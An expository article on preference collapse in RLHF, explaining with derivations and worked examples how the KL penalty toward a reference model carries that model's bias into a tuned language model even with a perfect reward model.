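# Preference collapse under KL regularisation: how a reference model's bias survives a perfect reward model

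## How a reward model and a reference model shape a language model

Preference collapse is a failure that can occur when developers tune a language model on human judgements, in which a preference held by a sizeable share of people almost vanishes from the model's answers. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* for the extreme case of a milder distortion. For example, if people prefer apples to oranges by 70% to 30%, a tuned model might express that preference at 90% to 10%. They argue that this skew can appear even when the model's estimate of what people like is exactly right, so scarce and conflicting human feedback is not the only possible cause. Standard tuning also holds the model close to an earlier version of itself, called the reference model, whose biases carry over into the result.

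The seven authors work at the University of Pennsylvania and at universities in China and Singapore. They dated their first version May 28, 2024 and revised it in August 2025, and the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* accepted it. Penn DBEI, the university's department of biostatistics, epidemiology and informatics, lists it in the journal's special issue on statistical science in artificial intelligence. A tuned model leans towards whatever its reference model favoured, which can just as well be the minority's choice. The department's notice describes the problem more narrowly, as training that favours majority opinions.

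### The three training steps

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses y for any prompt x. Reinforcement learning researchers call this distribution the policy and write it as π(y|x).

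A language model pre-trained on a large body of text continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. The usual remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey from a statistical perspective, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) still call it a central framework for aligning models with human preferences. OpenAI's InstructGPT illustrates the three steps of RLHF.

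The process begins with supervised fine-tuning. *Learning safe behaviour via justified human preferences and hypothetical queries* describes how labellers wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. One prompt, for example, asked for three things to do before going to bed, and the answer was to brush your teeth, wind down and limit screen time. The resulting model is a usable assistant with biases from its training text and from the people who wrote the demonstrations. Developers usually keep a frozen copy of it as the reference model, π_ref.

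The next step is reward modelling, in which the fine-tuned model produces two responses to the same prompt and a labeller picks the better one. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, the prompt is "Please suggest a drink" and the two responses suggest coffee and tea. Developers use many such choices to train a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number, r(x, y). The reward model often has the same architecture as the language model, with a different final layer.

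In the last step, policy optimisation, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The usual algorithm in RLHF is proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

### What a reward encodes

Labellers disagree. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier projects in which even trained labellers parted ways on somewhere between a fifth and two-fifths of comparisons. A reward model therefore needs a rule that connects its scores to *how many* people choose each response, and standard RLHF takes that rule from the Bradley–Terry–Luce model:

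P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = e^r(x, y₁) / (e^r(x, y₁) + e^r(x, y₂))

Only the gap between the two rewards matters, since adding the same amount to both doesn't change the split. If coffee has a reward of 0.85 and tea has a reward of 0, then e^0.85 is about 2.34, e^0 is 1, and coffee's share is 2.34/3.34, or 70%. A gap of 0.85 is therefore equivalent to a 70/30 split.

A preference share can also be converted back into a reward gap. If p* is the population share, meaning the fraction of people who prefer the first response, the reward gap that encodes it is its log-odds, L(p*) = ln(p*/(1 − p*)).

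| Population share for the first response | Reward gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 51% | 0.04 |
| 70% | 0.85 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 |

On this scale, a model that splits 90/10 in the fruit example behaves as though the gap were 2.20, while people's choices justify a gap of 0.85. The extra 1.35 must come from something other than their choices.

Developers fit the reward model by choosing rewards that make the labellers' recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison the training loss is −ln σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w and r_l are the rewards of the winning and losing responses and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u). Suppose 70 labellers in 100 pick coffee. The average loss is 0.69 if coffee's reward equals the alternative's, and 0.76 if it is 2.20 higher. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.61 at a gap of 0.85, which corresponds to a 70% preference for coffee. The loss therefore penalises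 exaggerated preferences, and with enough data and a flexible enough network, the reward model learns the true split. Preference collapse does not come from this step.

Real prompts allow far more than two responses. The Plackett–Luce model extends the rule to any number of them. In full it gives the probability of a complete ranking, but Xiao and colleagues need only the probability that a response comes first:

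P(y|x) = e^r(x, y) / Σ e^r(x, y′), summing over all possible responses y′

If we add water to the menu with a reward of −1, coffee gets 63%, tea 27% and water 10%. The ratio of coffee to tea is still 70 to 30, because in this model a third option never changes the ratio between the first two.

Both formulas assume that everyone shares one reward. They do not distinguish a population in which 70% of people always want coffee from one in which each person wants coffee 70% of the time. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) object in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that leading alignment methods assume a single preference model even though their users differ. Xiao and colleagues keep that assumption and argue that problems remain even when it holds.

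### The penalty and what it costs to move

If the last step maximised only reward, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response. With coffee at 0.85 and tea at 0, a policy that recommends coffee 70% of the time and tea 30% gets an average reward of 0.595, while one that always recommends coffee gets 0.85. Standard RLHF counteracts this pull towards a single response by penalising the policy's distance from the reference model.

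The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each response, take the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's, then average over the responses that the policy itself produces:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) · ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), summing over y

Say the reference model splits evenly between coffee and tea, and tuning has moved the policy to 90% coffee and 10% tea. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), which is 0.53 − 0.16, or 0.37. Two identical distributions have a divergence of zero.

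A policy diverges more from the reference model by making an improbable response common than by dropping it altogether. If the reference model favours coffee over tea 90/10, a policy that never suggests tea has a divergence of only 0.11, while an even split has a divergence of 0.51. The divergence from making tea more likely also grows as the reference model gets more one-sided. A 70/30 policy has a divergence of 0.15 from a 90/10 reference and 0.78 from a 99/1 reference. If the reference model gives tea no probability at all, any policy that ever suggests tea has infinite divergence.

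Reward and penalty together make up the objective that the last step maximises:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

Here E is the average over prompts and over the policy's own responses, and β is a positive number that the developer picks. The tuned policy is the one that maximises this expression. A large β keeps it near the reference model, and a small β lets it move further away to increase reward. With the even-handed reference model and the rewards of 0.85 and 0 from before, a 50/50 policy has an average reward of 0.425 and a divergence of 0. A 90/10 policy has an average reward of 0.765 and a divergence of 0.37. When β is 1, the expression is about 0.40 for the 90/10 policy, so the 50/50 policy is better. When β is 0.1, it is about 0.73 for the 90/10 policy, which is then much better.

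### Why developers want the penalty

Developers have good reasons for including this penalty, so deleting it is not an obvious fix for the bias that Xiao and colleagues trace to it.

The reward model is an estimate based only on labellers' comparisons of responses that the fine-tuned model wrote, so its scores are somewhat reliable for similar text and much less reliable for other text. A policy trained to raise its score can drift towards text that the reward model mistakenly scores highly but no labeller would like. This is usually called reward over-optimisation. A penalty for moving away from the reference model limits how far the policy can exploit such errors.

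The reference model is also needed to keep responses fluent. OPT-1.3B, a small open model that Xiao and colleagues used, has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, so there are about 10^47 possible ten-token responses. Nearly all of them are gibberish, and the reward model was not trained on gibberish. The reference model gives such strings almost no probability, so the KL penalty for generating them is very large.

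When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B with an objective that had no reference model, its output no longer read like human writing. Its perplexity was 2,344, compared with about 7 when they used the KL penalty. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens among which a model is choosing at each step, and lower values generally mean more natural text. The difference was far smaller for the larger Llama-2-7B (5.48 with the penalty and 7.15 without the reference model). Models evidently vary in how much they depend on the reference model for fluency, but a remedy for its bias has to preserve that fluency.

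### How far current training still uses it

The argument dates from 2024 and methods have changed since, but *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) still describes KL regularisation as ubiquitous in reinforcement learning for language models. The paper adds a third purpose to the two above, which is to prevent catastrophic forgetting, where new training erases old abilities. Its experiments concern reasoning, where the reward comes from checking an answer against the known solution. Some recent recipes for that kind of training drop the penalty, which is equivalent to setting β to zero.

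Training code that includes a KL penalty may also fail to optimise the objective as written. Summing over all possible responses is infeasible, so training programs estimate the divergence from samples. Shah and colleagues compared four ways of doing this. When a model trains on its own fresh output, only adding the plain log-ratio to the reward as a penalty gives the correct gradient on average. RLHF with PPO traditionally puts its penalty in the reward. GRPO, an algorithm popular for reasoning models, puts a different estimate directly into the training loss and so does not quite optimise the written objective. In a third arrangement, the penalty's gradient is zero on average. The results that Xiao and colleagues derive from the written objective should therefore apply best to classic RLHF and only loosely to some newer pipelines.

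Many developers now skip the reward model and the reinforcement learning, and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the labelled comparisons. *Toward large reasoning models*, a survey, presents DPO as a response to the amount of data and computing that full RLHF requires. DPO still uses a fixed reference model. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, compared with their relative probability under the reference model. *The Aloe Family recipe for open and specialized healthcare LLMs* describes a recent family of medical models whose developers used DPO in this standard form.

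Published methods for learning from human preferences still normally tie the model to a reference model. In their ICLR 2026 paper *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues call RLHF the standard paradigm. The largest commercial models may differ, since their makers mostly do not disclose what penalty they use, if any. The penalty is disappearing from training on problems with checkable answers, but the dispute matters least there, because a model should not give a wrong sum 30% of the time just because 30% of people would. Xiao and colleagues confine their demand to prompts with no single correct answer, where the reward comes from people's comparisons.

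## What it means for a model to match people's preferences

Calling a tuned model skewed requires a standard for what it should produce instead. Xiao and colleagues take theirs from people's choices. By their definition, a policy matches a reward model if it gives every response the probability that the Plackett–Luce formula assigns to people's choosing it:

π(y|x) = e^r(x, y) / Σ e^r(x, y′), summing over all possible responses y′

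The right-hand side is the formula that predicted people would pick coffee 63% of the time, tea 27% and water 10% from the three-drink menu. The definition uses the same formula to set how often the model should give each answer. A matching model that gets the same request a thousand times suggests water about a hundred times.

Pure reward maximisation ignores these proportions and puts all the probability on the highest-scoring response. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, 51% of labellers prefer one response and 49% prefer the other, but the maximiser gives the first response every time. If two labellers in a hundred switched their preference from the first to the second, the maximiser would always give the second, while a matching policy would shift by two percentage points.

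Matching requires more of the reward model than maximising does, because the sizes of the rewards have to be right as well as their order. Doubling every reward doesn't change which response a maximiser picks, but it changes a matching policy's 70/30 split to 84/16.

Xiao and colleagues argue for matching with the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. The chain might decide differently if its customers split 90/10 than if they split 20/80, so a model that misjudges the proportions could cost it money. The example is weaker than it looks, because a maximiser would also get both cases right, recommending the vegan dish at 90/10 and the meat dish at 20/80. Proportions start to matter when the chain needs to tell 90/10 from 51/49, because at 51/49 it might want both dishes. Even then, one answer from a matching model reveals very little about the split,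 so the chain would have to ask many times and count the answers, or just ask for an estimate of the percentages.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) illustrates the worry about minority views with a hypothetical survey on the best way to reduce income inequality. In the survey, 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. A model that gives the minimum wage answer a probability of 99% could reinforce the dominant view as more people get their information from such models. A matching model would give each answer the same probability as its share of the survey, which Slocum and colleagues call proportional representation.

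Xiao and colleagues don't require a model to match people's preferences on every prompt, because some questions have a single correct answer and a reward model may generalise badly to some prompts. Matching is open to objections even on questions of taste.

### Serving people and sampling by votes

Suppose 70 people in 100 always want coffee, 30 always want tea, and the model doesn't know who is asking. If it always suggests coffee, it pleases 70% of them. If it matches their preferences by suggesting coffee 70% of the time and tea 30% of the time, it pleases 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. Matching pleases fewer people than always suggesting the more popular drink, unless the split is 50/50 or everyone wants the same drink.

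The best reply is that the maximiser never gives tea drinkers what they want. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much weight one gives to equality. Economists have a family of formulas that vary this weight, and Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, suggest using them to score models against a "jury" of people with different tastes. At one end of the family is the plain average of everyone's satisfaction, and at the other is the satisfaction of the worst-off person alone. The geometric mean, which multiplies the satisfaction of all n people together and takes the nth root, lies in between.

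Under these formulas, if the model suggests coffee with probability q, each coffee drinker's satisfaction is q and each tea drinker's is 1 − q. The geometric mean is q^0.7 × (1 − q)^0.3, which is highest when 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q). This gives q = 0.7, which is the matching policy.

| What the policy maximises | Coffee suggested | Coffee drinkers pleased | Tea drinkers pleased | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
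| Average satisfaction | 100% | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Geometric mean (matching) | 70% | 70% | 30% | 58% |
| Satisfaction of the worst-off | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

So matching is a defensible compromise between efficiency and equality, at least when people have fixed and opposed tastes. It isn't the only one.

The maximiser's advantage also depends on everyone caring equally. Suppose one person's reward for coffee is 5 higher than for tea, and another's reward for tea is 10 higher than for coffee. Under the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, each picks their favourite more than 99% of the time, so their pooled votes are almost exactly even. Yet the average reward favours tea by 2.5, because the votes hardly reflect how strongly each person prefers their drink. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that with as few as two kinds of rater, no algorithm can always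 recover the average reward from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) extends this to the ranking of responses, showing that no algorithm can reliably learn which response has the higher average reward without information about which rater made which comparison.

Slocum and colleagues also mention a practical benefit of variety. Suppose that, for one type of geometry problem, 60% of the solutions people prefer use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates. A model that only tries constructions will fail on a problem that needs coordinates, however many times someone runs it. This is a reason to keep both approaches available, but not in any particular ratio.

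The objection still seems mostly right for a single piece of advice to one person. Using that person's own preferences, whether already known or found by asking, can work better than either policy. Without them, picking an answer at random is an odd way to help someone. Matching makes more sense across all of a model's answers, because millions of people see them and the same minority would otherwise never get the answer it prefers.

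### Noise and real disagreement

The compromise above assumed 70 people who always want coffee and 30 who always want tea. If instead every person wants coffee 70% of the time, always suggesting coffee pleases each of them 70% of the time and excludes nobody. If the 30% of votes for tea are mistakes, there is even less reason to reproduce them. The Bradley–Terry–Luce model gives the same reward gap of 0.85 in all three cases.

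The formula is compatible with different accounts of how raters choose. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) contrasts two of them. In the usual account, a randomly picked rater chooses each response with a probability that depends on its value. In the alternative, each rater's choice is fixed but reflects a personal bias, and the biases across the population follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution. Both accounts lead to the same shares. In a toy experiment, *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) combined two raters with strong and opposite tastes. Their pooled votes were near 50% over large regions, as if both were indifferent, and the model that assumed a single rater captured neither person's preferences.

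We therefore need data to tell how much of the disagreement between raters is noise. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. Even after setting aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences, the researchers found that raters disagreed about which response was better on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They read samples of these disagreements and found causes such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt in over 75% of them. For example, raters split over a 356-word and a 53-word answer to whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. Errors in the responses played a part in only 14% of the MultiPref disagreements and 24% of the HelpSteer2 ones.

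A plausible reason for disagreement doesn't show that each rater's taste is stable, even if it seems to favour matching. Someone might like the long answer on Monday and the short one on Thursday. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test in which ten people judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. People who pick their usual favourite 80% of the time would show this level of agreement if their two choices were independent, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

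Noise of that size would matter a lot. Suppose five-sixths of a population prefer coffee, one-sixth prefer tea, and everybody votes for their favourite 80% of the time. Coffee then gets 70% of the votes. A policy that matches the votes suggests tea 30% of the time, almost twice the share of people who prefer it. The test was tiny and concerned an unusual task (how a model should use its memory of a user), so 80% is only a rough guide. People were least consistent on choices they had marked as only slight preferences. This may partly explain why the result differs from that of Zhang and colleagues, who had filtered out pairs for which no preference was stronger than slight.

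Slocum and colleagues favour proportional representation, but they concede that giving the majority some extra weight can help. They trained on HH-RLHF, a public collection of dialogue comparisons that Xiao and colleagues also used, and they put disagreement between its raters at 37%. Much of this may be random error, which they think the extra weight would help cancel out, as a majority vote does. But some randomness isn't worth removing. If a writer doesn't care which of two synonyms appears in a sentence, a model that always uses the same one makes everybody's prose more alike for no benefit.

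Defenders of matching can fairly reply that developers should fix noise in the data, by asking people twice or recording who said what. But Zhang and colleagues note that developers usually combine several raters' votes on a pair into one majority label. If three raters are drawn from a population in which 70% prefer coffee, the majority picks coffee 78% of the time, so a reward model fitted to those labels exaggerates the split before any policy matches it. They also found that reward models favoured one response about as strongly on pairs that divided raters as on pairs where raters agreed, even after training on every individual vote, so a policy can match such a reward model without matching people's preferences.

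### Counting phrasings

The formula for the matching policy sums over responses, which are strings of words. Suppose people are evenly divided between opinions A and B, and the model can express A in three ways and B in one. If all four responses have the same reward, every comparison between two of them is 50/50, and each gets a probability of 25%. Opinion A therefore gets 75%, solely because there are more ways to say it.

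Economists have known a version of this problem since 1960, when Gérard Debreu raised it as an objection to the psychologist Duncan Luce's choice axiom, which underlies the Bradley–Terry–Luce and Plackett–Luce models. In the textbook example, a commuter is indifferent between driving and taking a red bus, and does each half the time. The city then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical to the red one. Luce's axiom keeps the ratio between driving and the red bus at one to one, so the model predicts that the commuter will now drive a third of the time. In reality, the commuter would still drive half the time, because the colour of the bus makes no difference to the choice between driving and taking a bus.

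Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, apply the argument to language models, with "dog", "cat" and "feline" in place of the car and the buses. (IIA stands for independence of irrelevant alternatives, the usual name for this fixed-ratio assumption.) They also analyse a training method that fits the policy's own probabilities to pairwise votes, with the aim of reflecting the spread of people's preferences. In their example, 60% of people prefer messages of one kind, which has 10 equivalent phrasings, and 40% prefer another kind, which has n. With enough data, the policy produces the popular kind with probability 15/(15 + n). This is the correct 60% when n is 10 but only 13% when n is 100, even though the policy still matches the votes on every pair of responses.

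Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favour long answers. An idea that takes a thousand words to explain has far more near-equivalent wordings than one that takes ten, so it gets more of the total even if fewer people like it.

The same count probably explains the gibberish that OPT-1.3B wrote without a reference model, as Xiao and colleagues suggest. If one in 10^20 possible ten-token strings were readable, and people preferred each readable string to each gibberish string by a million to one, the gibberish would still have 10^14 times as much probability in total. Readable text would make up half of the output only if the reward gap were 46, although a gap of 4.60 already means that 99% of people prefer the readable string.

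In principle, rewards could correct for the number of phrasings. If people were evenly divided between A and B and chose from all four responses at once, the three phrasings of A would share half the votes, and each would get a sixth. Their fitted rewards would then be 1.10 lower than B's, and the matching policy would give A and B 50% each. But developers mostly collect comparisons of two responses, where the phrasings don't split the vote, and nobody can show a labeller every possible answer.

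Procaccia and colleagues address a related problem. They show that adding near-duplicate responses to the training data can change the rewards that standard methods learn, and they prevent this by giving less weight to responses that resemble others. This keeps the rewards stable, but under the matching policy three phrasings with equal rewards still add up to 75% of the probability. Fixing that would require a way to count meanings instead of strings.

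Another possible standard is the maximal lottery, a rule from voting theory that picks the mixture of options no other mixture would beat in an average head-to-head vote. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) compares it with standard RLHF on simulated preferences. With two options, both approaches chose the one the majority preferred. When a third option was added, RLHF gave almost all its probability to the option it had previously rejected, while the maximal lottery kept its original choice. However, a maximal lottery gives all the probability to the majority's option even if the majority is only 51%, so it avoids the problem by not matching the proportions of people's preferences.

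A reference model offers some protection here too. If all rewards are equal, maximising reward minus the KL penalty leaves the reference model's distribution unchanged, however many phrasings each opinion has. So if the reference model expresses A and B equally often overall, the trained model will too. Removing the reference model removes its bias, but also this protection.

### Representing a spread of views

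Matching people's preferences is one way for a model to serve a public that disagrees. Sorensen and colleagues give the best-known classification, with three ways for a model to be "pluralistic". An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question; the name comes from the political term for the range of acceptable opinion. A steerably pluralistic model can adopt a particular perspective on request. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as some chosen population would. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) defines distributional pluralism in nearly the same way, but only requires responses to correspond "roughly" to the population. It lists OpinionsQA and GlobalOpinionsQA as the two widely used tests. Both consist of survey questions with fixed options, which avoids the problem of counting different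 phrasings of an answer.

Sorensen and colleagues argue for pluralism in general on the grounds that standard training treats differences between people as noise around an average, when those differences are information worth keeping. They also appeal to a long tradition in political philosophy that values the coexistence of competing views, and to evidence that exposure to diverse ideas improves deliberation. Most of this supports showing people several views, but not proportional sampling in particular. They argue for distributional pluralism specifically on the grounds that researchers use language models to stand in for populations, for example to pilot a survey or simulate a society, and these uses clearly depend on getting the proportions right.

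Matching the distribution of people's preferences has limits. A harmful view that 10% of people hold would appear in 10% of answers unless developers first rule it out as unreasonable. A company that runs customer support probably doesn't want random variation at all. Somebody also has to choose whose preferences to match, which is hard for a general assistant with users all over the world.

In practice, the population is whoever the developer hires. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared the judgements of crowdworkers and screened experts on MultiPref, where two people from each group rated every pair of responses. On the 2,885 pairs where the two raters in each group agreed with each other, the groups preferred opposite responses 9.2% of the time. Chance could produce this much disagreement without any real difference between the groups. If all four raters shared the same favourite and each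 picked it 80% of the time, the groups would disagree in about 11% of the cases where both were unanimous, leaving ties aside.

The main alternative to matching is Overton pluralism, in which a single answer presents the range of reasonable opinions. Someone who asks a matching model the income question once has a 10% chance of hearing that lower taxes on the wealthy are the best approach, with no sign that nine people in ten chose something else. An Overton answer avoids this by setting out all four options. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to write such answers, and cites earlier calls for alignment research to move from distributional to Overton pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues point out that if developers define the range of reasonable opinion badly, an Overton model falsely presents fringe views as equal to the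 rest.

The two goals conflict less than they seem to, because preferring a response is different from holding a view. A person who favours a higher minimum wage may still prefer an answer that lays out all the options. A matching policy in the sense of Xiao and colleagues reproduces people's preferences between *responses*, so it need not reproduce the survey's 55/20/15/10 split. If people chose the overview over a one-sided answer by 90 to 10, the policy would produce the overview nine times as often as the one-sided answer. Whether it would favour overviews depends on what labellers like, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that people tend to like assertive answers.

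### Which claims depend on matching

Xiao and colleagues define algorithmic bias as the gap between the tuned policy and the matching policy. This treats matching as the standard, and someone who rejects that standard can accept all their mathematics and still deny that the gap is a fault. Their claim that the regulariser which achieves matching is the right correction depends on the same standard, as does the score they use to test it. That score compares two responses at a time, so the number of phrasings doesn't distort it, but a good score doesn't guarantee that each opinion appears as often as it should.

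Some claims about preference collapse hold whatever one thinks a model should aim for. Whether the KL penalty carries the reference model's bias into the tuned policy, and whether a perfect reward model would prevent this, are mathematical questions about which policy maximises the objective. If that bias can make a model favour the response that most people reject, then people who think a model should always give the most popular answer have as much reason to object as people who think it should give each answer as often as people prefer it.

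Calling preference collapse a problem assumes only that a response 30% of people prefer should not be almost absent from the model's output. It does not assume that the response should appear exactly 30% of the time. A strict maximiser, who thinks the model should always give the response most people prefer, would disagree and would see a problem only if the majority's preference vanished.

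## How the reference model's bias enters the tuned model

An undisputed formula gives the exact policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) took it from earlier work and used it in *Direct Preference Optimization* to design a simpler training method. Xiao and colleagues use the same formula to argue that standard RLHF targets the wrong distribution.

### Solving for the tuned policy

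The solution takes a few lines of algebra. It holds for each prompt separately, so we can leave x out of the notation. As a single sum over responses, the objective is

Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β · ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

Taking the factor −β outside the sum turns the reward term into −r(y)/β. Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of e^(r(y)/β), it can move inside the other logarithm:

−β · Σ π(y) · ln(π(y) / (π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β)))

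This is almost −β times a KL divergence. The obstacle is that the quantities π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1, so they aren't a probability distribution. Dividing each of them by their total, Z, produces one that does:

π_tuned(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

With this distribution in the denominator, the objective becomes

β · ln Z − β · KL(π‖π_tuned)

Z depends on the reference model, the rewards and β, but not on the policy, so training can only affect the second term. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Therefore, π_tuned is the only policy that maximises the objective.

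We can check this with the earlier coffee and tea example. If the reference model gives each drink a probability of 50%, the rewards are 0.85 for coffee and 0 for tea, and β is 1, then Z is 0.5 × 2.34 + 0.5 × 1, or 1.67. Coffee's optimal probability is 1.17/1.67, or 70%, and the maximum of the objective is ln Z, or 0.513. The divergence from this 70/30 optimum is 0.088 for a 50/50 policy and 0.116 for a 90/10 policy. Subtracting these from 0.513 gives objective values of 0.425 and 0.397, which match those computed directly from the reward and penalty.

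*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gets the same answer with calculus, by setting the derivative of the objective to zero while keeping the probabilities' sum at 1. This gives the solution in logarithms:

ln π_tuned(y) = ln π_ref(y) + r(y)/β + a constant

In this form, it is easy to see that the reward adds to the reference model's log-probabilities and doesn't replace them.

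The result depends on several assumptions. *DreOPD* (2026), which applies it to flow-matching models (a type of generator common for images), assumes that rewards are bounded, so that Z is finite, and considers only policies whose outputs the reference model could also produce. Xiao and colleagues also assume that the network can represent any distribution over responses and that training finds the best one. Neither assumption holds perfectly in real training, but the algebra also covers imperfect policies. As *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) points out, a policy falls short of the objective's maximum by exactly β times its divergence from π_tuned. Maximising reward under a KL penalty is therefore equivalent to imitating π_tuned, and better optimisation brings the policy closer to that target, even if the target differs from what people want.

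Unlike this target, the matching policy, e^r(y) / Σ e^r(y′), has no factor π_ref(y) and doesn't divide the reward by β.

### Odds multiply

When we compare two responses, Z cancels, and so does every other response the model could have given:

π_tuned(y₁) / π_tuned(y₂) = (π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)) · e^((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

A perfect reward model has a reward gap of L(p*), the log-odds of the population share. Taking logarithms of both sides then gives a short rule for the tuned policy's share of the first response, counting only these two:

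L(tuned share) = L(p_ref) + L(p*)/β

Adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds, so when β is 1, the tuned policy's odds are the reference model's odds times the population's odds. If 70% of people prefer coffee, the population's odds are 7 to 3. A reference model that suggests coffee 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1. The product is 28 to 3, so the tuned policy suggests coffee about 90% of the time.

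| People who prefer the first response | Reference share | Product of odds | Tuned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 7/3 × 1 = 7/3 | 70% |
| 70% | 80% | 7/3 × 4 = 28/3 | 90% |
| 70% | 30% | 7/3 × 3/7 = 1 | 50% |
| 40% | 99% | 2/3 × 99 = 66 | 98.5% |

The tuned policy reaches the right split only when the reference model gives both responses equal probability. Xiao and colleagues plot this relation for a range of reference shares with β at 1. The tuned policy gives the first response too much probability when its reference share is above 50%, and too little when it is below. A reference share of about 79% would be enough to produce the 90/10 split in their fruit example.

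Training with a penalty for moving away from an 80/20 reference model leads to a policy further from the population's 70/30 than the reference model was, because such a policy scores higher on the objective. If training leaves the policy at 80/20, the average reward is 0.68 and there is no penalty. To match the population, the policy would have to suggest coffee less often, which lowers the reward and adds a penalty, for a total of 0.57, less than with no training. Moving to 90/10 also incurs a small penalty but raises the reward by more, for a total of 0.73.

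More generally, training shifts the log-odds by L(p*)/β, whatever the reference model's log-odds are. The objective has no term that compares the policy's split with the population's, so if the reference model already favours the popular response too strongly, training strengthens that preference further.

In the last row of the table, 60% of people prefer the second response, and the reward correctly reflects this. But tuning only lowers the first response's probability from 99% to 98.5%, so the second response appears just 1.5% of the time because of the reference model's bias. Similarly, when 70% of people prefer the first response, the tuned model still favours the second if the reference model gives the first a probability below 30%.

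### Counting the same preference twice

Suppose the reference model already suggests coffee 70% of the time, as often as people prefer it. Ideally, training would change nothing, but the odds still multiply: 7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9, so the tuned policy suggests coffee 84.5% of the time. The population's preference is counted twice, once in the reference model and again in the reward. Staying at 70/30 incurs no KL penalty and gives an objective of about 0.59, while moving to 84.5% raises it to about 0.66, even after the penalty.

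Further rounds of training make the error worse. If the developer uses the tuned model as the new reference model and trains again with the same rewards, coffee's share rises to 93% after the second round and 97% after the third. Three rounds with β at 1 have the same optimum as a single round with β at one-third.

A reference model could plausibly be near the population's distribution, since supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate people. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, fine-tuned four small models on answers to three large social surveys. They measured how often two independent answers to the same question matched. Before this fine-tuning, the typical rate in three of the four models was 1.6 to 2.9 times the rate among survey respondents. With enough survey data, all four came close to the human rate. This measures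 spread, so it can't distinguish a 70/30 model from a 30/70 one, and survey answers are not preferences between responses. Still, the result suggests that ordinary fine-tuning can remove much of a model's excess concentration. Preference training with a KL penalty could then restore some of it.

Double counting would not happen if the reward measured only what the reference model gets wrong. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* constructs such a reward for a toy problem with two bell-shaped clusters of outputs. The reward is positive for outputs the reference model produces too rarely and negative for those it produces too often. With this reward, the tuned policy reproduces the desired distribution exactly.

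In the coffee example, with an 80/20 reference model and β at 1, correcting for the reference model's bias would require a reward that implies odds of 7/3 divided by 4, or 7 to 12. That reward would misrepresent people's preferences, because it implies that only 37% of them prefer coffee. A reward model trained on labellers' choices learns the 70% instead, and has no information about what the reference model already favours.

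### The tilt and the effect of β

Subtracting L(p*) from both sides of the log-odds rule separates the two distortions:

L(tuned share) − L(p*) = L(p_ref) + (1/β − 1) · L(p*)

The first term on the right is the tilt from the reference model, which depends only on how that model splits probability between the two responses. The second term is the effect of β. A β below 1 sharpens the population's preference, and a β above 1 flattens it towards an even split. When β is 1, the second term is zero and only the tilt remains.

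The following table shows the tuned policy's share of a response that 70% of people prefer.

| β | Reference share 50% | Reference share 80% | Reference share 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 86% | 40% |
| 1 | 70% | 90% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 96% | 70% |

The column for the even-handed reference model shows the effect of β alone. Sharpening exaggerates the majority's lead, but neither sharpening nor flattening can make the less popular response more likely than the more popular one. Only the tilt can do that, as in the top right corner. A strict maximiser could therefore accept the sharpening but not the tilt.

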